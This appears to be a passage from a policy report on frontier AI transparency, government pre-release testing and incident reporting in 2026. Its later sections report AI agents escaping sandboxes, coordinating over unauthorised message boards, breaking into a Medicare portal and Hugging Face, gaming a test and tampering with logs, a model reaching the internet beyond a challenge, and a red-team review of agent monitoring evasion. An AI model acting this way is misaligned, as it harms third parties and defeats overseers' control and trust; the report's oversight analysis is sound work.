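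Another example is less convincing. Meta had once disclosed that it trained a model on 16,000 chips of a particular type. For Llama 4 it gave the type of chip but not the number, which the researchers count as a partial step backward. However, Meta also disclosed that training took 7.38 million chip-hours, which would be more useful than the number of chips to an official estimating the training compute.

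The share of companies that submit reports is the best sign that they have become less willing to cooperate, because it doesn't depend on the questions. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies that the researchers contacted submitted reports (74%), compared with 7 of 23 in 2025 (30%), according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One company said that its team was too busy. The two groups of companies were again different, but Anthropic and Mistral both prepared reports in 2024 and not in 2025. This probably lowered their scores. Reports written by the researchers scored about half as much on average as those written by companies, partly because the researchers can't include unpublished facts.

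Frontier developers probably disclosed somewhat less in 2025 than in 2024, though the fall from 58 to 41 is a poor measure of how much less. The index also can't measure the effects of the new laws, because it covers models that were companies' flagships in May 2025, before the disclosure duties in Europe or California applied.

### What companies now publish more of

However, OpenAI's notices about Astra disclosed serious problems before the model was released. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists nine OpenAI reports on malicious use of its models between February 2024 and February 2026. Anthropic publishes similar accounts, including one in November 2025 about what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI.

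The transparency index gives little weight to this kind of disclosure. It has one indicator for security incidents and one for misuse incidents, so a detailed account of an attack could earn a company a point or two. Publishing how much water it used to train a model can earn as much, though most officials responsible for public safety would rather have the account of the attack.

Frontier developers seem to have become more open about what their models do but more secretive about how they build them. That would help some regulators, such as those responsible for cybersecurity, but make compute thresholds harder to enforce.

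The length of companies' documents is weak evidence of how transparent they are. Answers in the transparency index have grown longer, partly because companies now explain why they won't answer. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information for 27 of the 100 indicators. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and design, even though many companies in the index publish a model card or technical report.

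Published incidents also don't show how common such incidents are. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents to assess how well 13 organizations report their models' effects on the world. (Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that large technology companies helped to found.) The report found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how often serious incidents and other harms occur. It rated the leading companies' progress on reporting incidents and policy violations as moderate and everyone else's as limited. These ratings are rough, and two versions of the results on the same page give different ratings, limited and moderate, for the weaker companies' progress on sharing usage information.

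The lack of information about how often misuse happens is a more serious problem than the ratings. Companies choose which cases of misuse to publish, so governments can learn from those cases what an attack looks like but not whether attacks are becoming more common. If OpenAI doubled its number of reports, the cause could be twice as much misuse, better detection, or more staff to write reports.

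### Disclosure behind closed doors

Partnership on AI also warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly rely on private disclosure. Its ratings don't measure this shift, but the confidential filings under California and EU law support the claim.

Partnership on AI reasonably objects that private disclosure can't create public trust. But when a developer tells officials something it won't publish, it still narrows the transparency gap between developers and governments, even though its score in a public index stays the same. Confidential filing would also address most of Google's objection to revealing its training compute, since competitors wouldn't see the number.

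The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, comes closest to examining what companies promise to tell governments. One indicator in its summer 2026 index covers companies' commitments to notify governments about serious incidents and dangerous capabilities. Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence collected up to June 3. The institute kept 35 of its 37 indicators from the previous edition, so comparisons over time are more reliable than with the transparency index.

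| Company | Winter 2025 edition | Summer 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Would notify a US government body if a model needed more than a set level of protection | Has procedures for reporting incidents under California and EU law |
| OpenAI | No commitment found | No written requirement to notify any outside body |
| Google DeepMind | Aims to share information about serious unmitigated risks | Same |
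| Meta | No commitment found | Will give authorities summaries of internal-use risks "as appropriate" |
| xAI | No commitment found | No commitment found |

Anthropic's new procedures cite the laws directly, and Meta's summaries closely resemble the ones that SB 53 requires, so the laws have probably changed what these two companies write down. These documents are better evidence of the laws' effect than the published safety frameworks, which existed before the laws did.

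OpenAI's entry comes from its own answer to the institute's survey and presumably describes company policy, since SB 53 requires OpenAI to report critical safety incidents regardless of its policy. Two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about its plan to delay Astra, although anyone relying on the index would have expected it not to.

Officials learn less from the overall grades than from this single indicator. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a B− for information sharing despite the missing notification policy, because notification is one of ten indicators in that category and the experts can weigh them as they like. Two of the others are whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until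 there is strong public support and scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could keep governments fully informed and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about the ban.

In the survey, only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model. It said the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The institute responded by recommending that OpenAI assess the risks before staff use a model widely. Companies that didn't disclose their timing avoided that criticism, although the experts still ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. Reviewers who want companies to be more candid should take care that disclosure doesn't draw more criticism than silence.

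Neither group can check whether what companies publish is true. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that doesn't describe its practices.

The Chinese government may know a good deal about AI models even when their developers disclose little to the public. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored poorly in both indexes, and neither earned any points in the transparency index for monitoring its models after release. But Chinese rules require AI providers to file information about their algorithms, undergo security assessments before release and report unlawful content to the authorities. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that Chinese companies may also coordinate with their government in ways that the index doesn't capture. The government may know less about catastrophic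 risks, since the institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address the risks of frontier AI.

A high grade can be misleading too. Anthropic received a B+ for information sharing, the best grade of any company in that category, yet it earned none of the nine points for computation in the transparency index. The institute's information-sharing category doesn't cover training compute, so the grade gave no indication that most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below California's threshold, which the company revealed in December. Anthropic may have told state officials earlier in confidence, but neither index could have included a confidential disclosure.

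## What outside testers and inspectors have been able to see

Scored reviews can count what companies publish, but checking whether it is true requires someone outside the company to test the model or look at how the company works. How much they learn depends mostly on what the developer lets them use.

### Forms of access

| Form of access, from shallow to deep | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
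|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released product behaves, including faults the developer missed | Unreleased models, and what the model could do without its safeguards |
| Early access before release | Problems that the developer still has time to fix | Anything testers have no time to examine, and later changes to the model |
| Access with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model is able to do when it doesn't refuse | How the company itself uses the model |
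| Internal documents | Unpublished test results and incidents | Anything that nobody wrote down or handed over |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether daily practice matches the documents | Problems the staff haven't noticed and, for the public, whatever the evaluators must keep confidential |

A tester who has only the public product often can't tell why a model refused a request. If it declines to help design a pathogen, it may lack the ability, or a safeguard may be blocking the answer. The difference matters to a government because users find ways around safeguards. Testers can usually find out which it is by testing a version without safeguards, but they learn little that way about the product people will use, so they need both versions.

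Early access can be very short, as UK AISI found with Astra. When METR investigated an incident at OpenAI, the original plan allowed two days on site, according to a comment on the forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. OpenAI then invited the investigators back twice to look at more data.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are hard to place in the table. CAISI tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's models for security flaws and published its findings without needing an agreement with the company. A tester who downloads a model has very deep access to it but can't see the company's incident logs.

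### What CAISI and UK AISI have tested

By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

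The agreements seem to give officials much less access to the companies. NIST describes testing, joint research and information-sharing, but no right to read incident logs or question staff. The number of evaluations is hard to interpret, because 40 evaluations could mean 40 models or ten models tested on four subjects. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic left out other frontier companies and didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

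The UK's AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. That total counts systems, so it isn't comparable with totals that count evaluations. The work included studies of cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, autonomous behavior and models' influence on people. The institute calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. It began work in November 2023 and published its first public overview in December 2025.

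That overview includes a finding that no single company could have supplied. The institute's testers tried to find a general way around each model's safety rules, and the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as roughly a 40-fold improvement, but adds that every system tested remained vulnerable in some way and that protection varied between companies. Safeguards are therefore improving, but none is yet good enough to rely on alone. The institute makes no policy recommendations, so the government still has to decide how to respond.

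Both bodies depend on consent. Unlike the EU AI Office, neither can compel a developer to cooperate.

### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order to organize the American government's early access to powerful models. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out this procedure:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. They had 60 days to do so.
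2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models meet it, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
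5. The developer and the government work together to choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, not the release to the public, so officials might see a model well before everyone else. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer that gave officials only two days would still meet the terms.

The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI can still test for other dangers under its own agreements, but the order gives priority to hacking.

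Although developers choose whether to grant access, they have no say in whether the NSA labels their models. Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objects that a developer can neither see nor contest the classified test behind the label (Breaking Defense, 2026). Developers learn their results only "as appropriate". The damage is limited for now because the order attaches no duties to the label. It would matter much more if Congress later used the label to decide which models need permission.

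The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) describes this as a prohibition, but the wording is narrower. Agencies can't use the order as a legal basis for licensing, though Congress can still create a licensing system by statute.

The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear who will pay for the new work.

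### After the August deadline

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Constantin writes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but unpublished.

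Officials briefed companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that staff from the chipmaker Nvidia also attended. Constantin reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that those three and Meta had not seen the details before the meeting. Both reports could be true if the final version differed from the draft.

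That same week the White House told major developers that the program would not include open-weight models. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was promoting American open-source AI at a conference on the day developers heard this. The exclusion is also odd because a check before release matters most for open-weight models. A company can withdraw or patch a model that it runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded.

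A company can attend a briefing without taking part in the program. On August 27 the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that the agency wanted access to all the models and that many conversations were under way. He didn't name the companies or say whether any had provided an unreleased model, and Defense One cautioned that his comments didn't establish that the program was fully operating. "Access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government facility or using a model to test the security of classified networks.

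The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then, critics had sued federal agencies. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) describes the suit and the criticism from the nonprofit Protect Democracy. The Information reported that the suit had still not produced the key documents by November. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many models, if any, have been reviewed under the framework.

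Some of this secrecy is reasonable, such as hiding the questions on a hacking test. If a developer knew them, training on them could inflate its model's score, or the developer could train the model to score just below the threshold. But this risk does little to justify hiding who takes part, how long a review lasts or what follows from a bad result. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank that generally opposes regulation, objects to secrecy about the criteria, the participants and the reasoning behind decisions. Companies that officials didn't brief have a more practical complaint, because they have to decide whether to join a program without knowing its terms.

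### Too many officials in charge

In May, NIST described CAISI as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, the executive order gave the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA without mentioning CAISI. A week after that, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story and describes a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees.

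Responsibility had been unclear even before the order. In April the NSA and CAISI had access to Claude Mythos Preview, but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CISA protects civilian networks, and Mythos Preview was the model that most worried network defenders. Amazon's contact in the administration for its safety concerns about Anthropic was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

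Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that CAISI is easy to push aside because no statute sets out its duties. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, adds that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the same two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier. By October the agency had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month Trump also gave the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the job of coordinating federal work on AI.

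A White House official defended the move, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. The argument has some merit, since test results are useless if they never reach anyone who can act on them. But testers lose some independence if they answer to the people whose policy the results might undermine. By November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) adds that officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office.

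The silence also affects Congress. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asks Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI keep publishing as far as possible. His argument is mostly about competitiveness: outside researchers learn from CAISI's findings, and its reports on DeepSeek warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese models. A more serious problem for rule-making is that Congress would have to write any binding law on testing, yet even a senator from the president's party had to request the results by letter. The tests may well have narrowed the knowledge gap between developers and a few executive-branch officials while leaving legislators about as uninformed as before.

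### Working inside the company

Somebody has to examine a developer's systems to find out whether the developer would notice its model misbehaving on the company's own computers, because testing the model doesn't show this.

The best public example is a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which is supposed to catch AI agents that act against the company's intentions. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes the three-week review, which one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carried out from July 21 to August 11. They examined how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether agents could in principle evade or disable the monitoring. They could read OpenAI's code, internal documentation and details of how the monitoring worked, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.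 They found a number of previously unknown vulnerabilities.

Testing through the public product would not have produced that conclusion. But the full 61-page report went only to OpenAI staff. The public account appeared on October 22, seven weeks after the release of Astra, and described the monitoring as it stood in July. The reviewers didn't assess the changes OpenAI was already making, so an official who read their account would know that the system had gaps in July but not whether OpenAI had since closed them.

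In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators immediately. Evaluators with continuing, employee-like access can follow a problem from discovery to repair and notice if the company's practices slip as a release date approaches. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also ask them to leave, and evaluators may become reluctant to criticize people they work with every day. Governments will learn only what the evaluators are free to pass on. Amodei now wants the law to require embedded evaluators, which would at least make them harder to remove.

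Inspectors also depend on employees who feel able to talk to them. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

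Outsiders can't judge who is right without the investigation's evidence, and both sides could be partly right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something that company policy forbids. But employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less, whatever the reason for the firings. California's whistleblower law offers them little reassurance, because it doesn't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. Governments that want to rely on embedded evaluators would do well to require written rules on what staff may tell them.

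### Anthropic's proposal for mandatory testing

Every kind of access described so far, apart from the EU's, depends on the developer's permission. Amodei's June 2026 proposal for aviation-style regulation would change that by making outside testing mandatory and letting the government block a model's release. Congress would have to pass a law, because the executive order can't be the basis for such a system. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives a reason to go beyond the order, arguing that people shouldn't have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

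One objection is that testing would delay releases, though the tests would be a small expense for companies of this size. Meta argues that even a month could end the country's lead. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, leading time horizons grow by about 21% in 30 days (2^(30/110) ≈ 1.21), so a company that had to wait a month would be selling a model roughly a fifth behind what an unregulated rival could offer by then. That is a real disadvantage, but it would end a national lead only if the lead was already very small. Developers could shorten the delay by giving testers access while their own staff are trying out the model. A small developer would find it harder to absorb the cost, which is an argument for exempting companies whose models are well behind the frontier.

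Critics also worry that the biggest companies would shape the tests to suit themselves. They have some grounds for this. If Constantin is right, three of the biggest developers reviewed the voluntary framework in draft, while other companies couldn't read even the final version. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that critics fear the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. Early access to a powerful model is valuable, so whoever helps choose the "trusted partners" can give them an advantage. Publishing the criteria and the list of partners would address many of these concerns. Anthropic's idea of assigning assessors at random would also help.

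The possibility of political misuse is more troubling. A government that can block dangerous models can also call a model dangerous because it dislikes the developer. Defense One reports that the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk when the company refused to loosen some of its limits on military use, and that a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The Congressional Research Service reports that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. An export-control dispute over the company's Mythos 5 model temporarily cut off access for parts of the NSA.

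All of this happened without a licensing law, so refusing to pass one doesn't keep the government from interfering with models. A good statute might restrain the government by listing the grounds on which it can block a release and letting the developer appeal. Amodei's proposal to limit the power to four kinds of risk is a start. But a court can enforce such a limit only if it can see the evidence, and under the current order the evidence would be the result of a classified test. The testers would also need more independence than CAISI has had this year. The objection is therefore strong against giving the present system a veto, but weaker against mandatory testing in general.

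The last common objection is the risk of leaks. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers. A copy of a frontier model without its safeguards would be an especially attractive target. Officials can avoid holding copies by testing models on the developer's computers, but the developer may then be able to see the tests, which would undermine the benchmark's secrecy. Evaluators would have to decide which risk is worse for each kind of test. The risk of leaks is smaller for most questions about a company's practices, because inspectors can read documents on the premises and leave them there.

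### How much a passed test proves

More access helps only if testers can understand what they see. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, explains that safety increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models before deployment, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. The institute's later report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

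If testers catch a model doing something dangerous, they know it can do it, however hard the model was to examine. If they find nothing, the model may be safe or they may have missed the problem, and the second explanation becomes more likely as oversight gets harder. CAISI could therefore double its number of evaluations and still be less sure about the newest models than it was about earlier ones. A law that blocked models after failed tests would stop some dangerous releases, but officials would have less and less reason to trust the models that passed.

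## How long governments took to learn of serious incidents

Testing before release will miss some dangers, so governments also need to hear quickly about incidents. How quickly they hear depends on when the developer notices the incident, when it decides to report it, and whether the report reaches an official who can act on it. In the best-documented case, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal in June 2026, and the company told the government 83 days later.

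### How incident reporting works

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, also distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing and incident response. Reporting is usually a legal duty triggered by a particular event. Information sharing is usually voluntary, such as when a developer briefs an agency about a worrying capability before any incident has occurred. It depends on trust, so companies will share less if they expect a penalty for it. The developer normally leads the response during an incident.

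A law on incident reporting must specify what counts as an incident, who must report it, to whom, how fast, and who may read the report. In California, confidential reports go to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours in an emergency. Arnold and Llerena (2026) note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary.

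Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to tell the AI Office about serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But the EU's voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

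All these duties are recent. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### The Medicare portal

The Australian government has published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the Medicare breach, enough to follow it nearly hour by hour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence of events.

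Early on June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on the company's instructions, without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

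OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of past activity covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On September 10 the company emailed Services Australia at an address for public tips about security flaws. Nobody read the message for almost 36 hours, and staff then spent several days confirming the flaw. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. The public learned of it on September 24, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

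The 92 days between the breach and the prime minister's office hearing of it divide as follows:

- 54 days before OpenAI had recorded the breach
- 29 days before OpenAI told the government
- 9 days inside the government

A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could have shortened only the 29 days. With California's 15-day limit, OpenAI would have had to write by August 27, which is still 69 days after the event. A 72-hour limit would have brought this down to 57. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company had recorded the breach, so better monitoring would have helped more than a stricter deadline. (OpenAI may have known somewhat before August 12, in which case more of the delay was the company's choice.)

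Australia has no dedicated AI safety law. The government hopes to introduce one in 2027, and the breach has strengthened its case. Foreign laws would not have helped much. Reports under California's law go to the state government and those under the EU's go to EU authorities, so a country whose website an agent breaks into may have no right to be told.

Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the late disclosure. The complaint is fair, but the government's own channel also worked badly. The email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and they treated the message as a tip about a software flaw although it also gave notice of a break-in. The case fits the Forum's warning that a reporting duty doesn't create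 the capacity to respond.

### Hugging Face

The Hugging Face attack became public much faster, though OpenAI had missed warnings for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's agents had been getting around their restrictions since May. On May 26 an internal team saw agents exchanging messages through an unauthorized channel and reaching the internet when they weren't supposed to. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On July 5 responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests two days later.

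Agents got out again on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, then announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. A separate alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to evidence that matched Hugging Face's findings, and by July 20 they had connected that evidence to the attack. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

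American law enforcement probably knew about the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved. Hugging Face's statement mentioned a report to law enforcement agencies, according to The National (2026). The FBI declined to comment when the newspaper asked whether OpenAI had disclosed anything to federal authorities. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but gives no date. OpenAI also reported the attack to the EU AI Office.

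The first announcement left out important details. OpenAI (2026) called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said it involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A week later, it added that the unreleased model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release. In early August, OpenAI staff told a security conference that the agents had worked together through message boards (Fortune, 2026). The earlier warnings became widely known only in late August, when OpenAI published its technical report and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered it. An official who relied on public statements would have waited about five weeks for the facts that best showed whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack.

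At about the same time, METR published an outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, had used the unauthorized message board. They also found that the agents had developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system, partly by tampering with logs.

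METR says OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to METR's conclusions, except where its post notes otherwise. But the investigators concentrated on July 7 to July 13, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. Outsiders depend mostly on OpenAI's own account of the warnings in May and June.

### A pause and a capability

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes the pause and the controls that followed it. The episode came about ten weeks after agents escaped in the Hugging Face case, so a regulator would have had good reason to ask whether the repairs had worked. But a pause isn't a reportable event under the incident laws, and a model that reaches the internet without hurting anyone falls outside most of California's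 definition of an incident.

Claude Mythos Preview is a different kind of case because the news in April 2026 was about the model's capabilities. KQED describes a test in which a researcher challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message. The model did so, then went beyond the challenge by finding a way to reach the wider internet. Nobody had been harmed, so there was no incident in the legal sense. Officials learned about the model through direct access, which the NSA and CAISI had that month but CISA did not.

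This was information sharing in the Forum's terms, and it reached some of the right people before any harm occurred. But it depended on Anthropic's willingness to share and on which agencies had a relationship with the company. The relevant delay in such a case is the time between the developer's first alarming test result and its first briefing of officials, and no incident-reporting deadline covers that period.

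| Case | Event | Developer knew | A government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 (54 days) | September 10, by email (83 days) | September 24 (97 days) |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 (9 days from the start) | Of the attack, by July 16, from the victim; of OpenAI's role, by July 21 | Of the attack, July 16; of OpenAI's role, July 21 (10 days) |
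| OpenAI's September pause | By September 20 | By September 20 | Unclear | By November |
| Claude Mythos Preview | No harmful event | By April | By April | April |

The two break-ins differ mainly in who noticed them. Hugging Face's security team detected the attack within days and made it public, so OpenAI could compare evidence with a victim that was already investigating. Services Australia hadn't noticed its breach, which stayed unknown until OpenAI searched its own old records.

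### Would any law have required a report?

The Hugging Face attack is the best case for testing the state laws because it damaged another company but injured no one. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words. Arnold and Llerena point out that, without injuries, only the category on deception could apply. A report would be due only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, and in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

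When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's finding about the logs makes it easier to argue that the agents were deceptive. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better, since the test was designed to elicit hacking against an assigned target, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company.

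The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet, because the damage was so far below the law's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. But OpenAI's technical report called the agents' capabilities "a critical shift in the security landscape", which a prosecutor could cite against the company. California considered the attack below the reporting threshold, and the wording allows that view.

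If the attack had counted, and discovery meant July 20, the deadlines would have been:

| Rule | Deadline | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | August 4 |
| New York's RAISE Act (in effect from 2027) | 72 hours | July 23 |
| EU code of practice, for a cybersecurity breach | 5 days | July 25 |

Illinois's SB 315 wouldn't have changed the outcome, because it has the same trigger as the other two state laws.

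OpenAI's public announcement came before all three dates, so the laws would have done little to speed up disclosure, although they could have produced more detail if they had required it.

An earlier reporting trigger would have made more difference. If developers had been required to report whenever agents took control of the company's own systems, OpenAI would have had to report the event it discovered on July 5. The report would have been due on July 20 under a 15-day deadline, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended, or on July 8 under a 72-hour deadline, three days before the attack began. If the rule had also covered the unauthorized internet access that staff saw on May 26, even a 15-day deadline would have required a report by June 10, a month before the attack.

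Officials probably couldn't have used that month. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' message board. An official with a short written summary would probably have understood it less well. But the duty to write a report might have made someone senior at OpenAI look at the evidence sooner.

### The research exemption in Europe

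In Europe, the dispute is over whether the AI Act applied. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The think tank cep's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* points out that the affected model was unreleased and the evaluation internal. On this reading, a company has no duty under the Act to report an incident while a model is still in testing, even if the model has escaped from the test.

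The exemption might not apply, for several reasons. It doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, according to MLex (2026), and an agent inside another company's working systems is in the real world, even though OpenAI never meant to test it there. One of the two models was also a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, although the unreleased model did most of the damage. The European Commission also told MLex that using a model internally might count as putting it on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) similarly warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are outside the Act.

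The Commission plans to decide case by case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that this doesn't give companies enough legal certainty. He said the Act would need updating if the exemption does cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for such models.

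Uuk's reading fits the law's purpose better, since there is little reason to exempt a test from safety rules once it has damaged someone else's computers. But as the law is worded, the exemption depends on whether a model is on the market, so a company could argue the opposite with some chance of success. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

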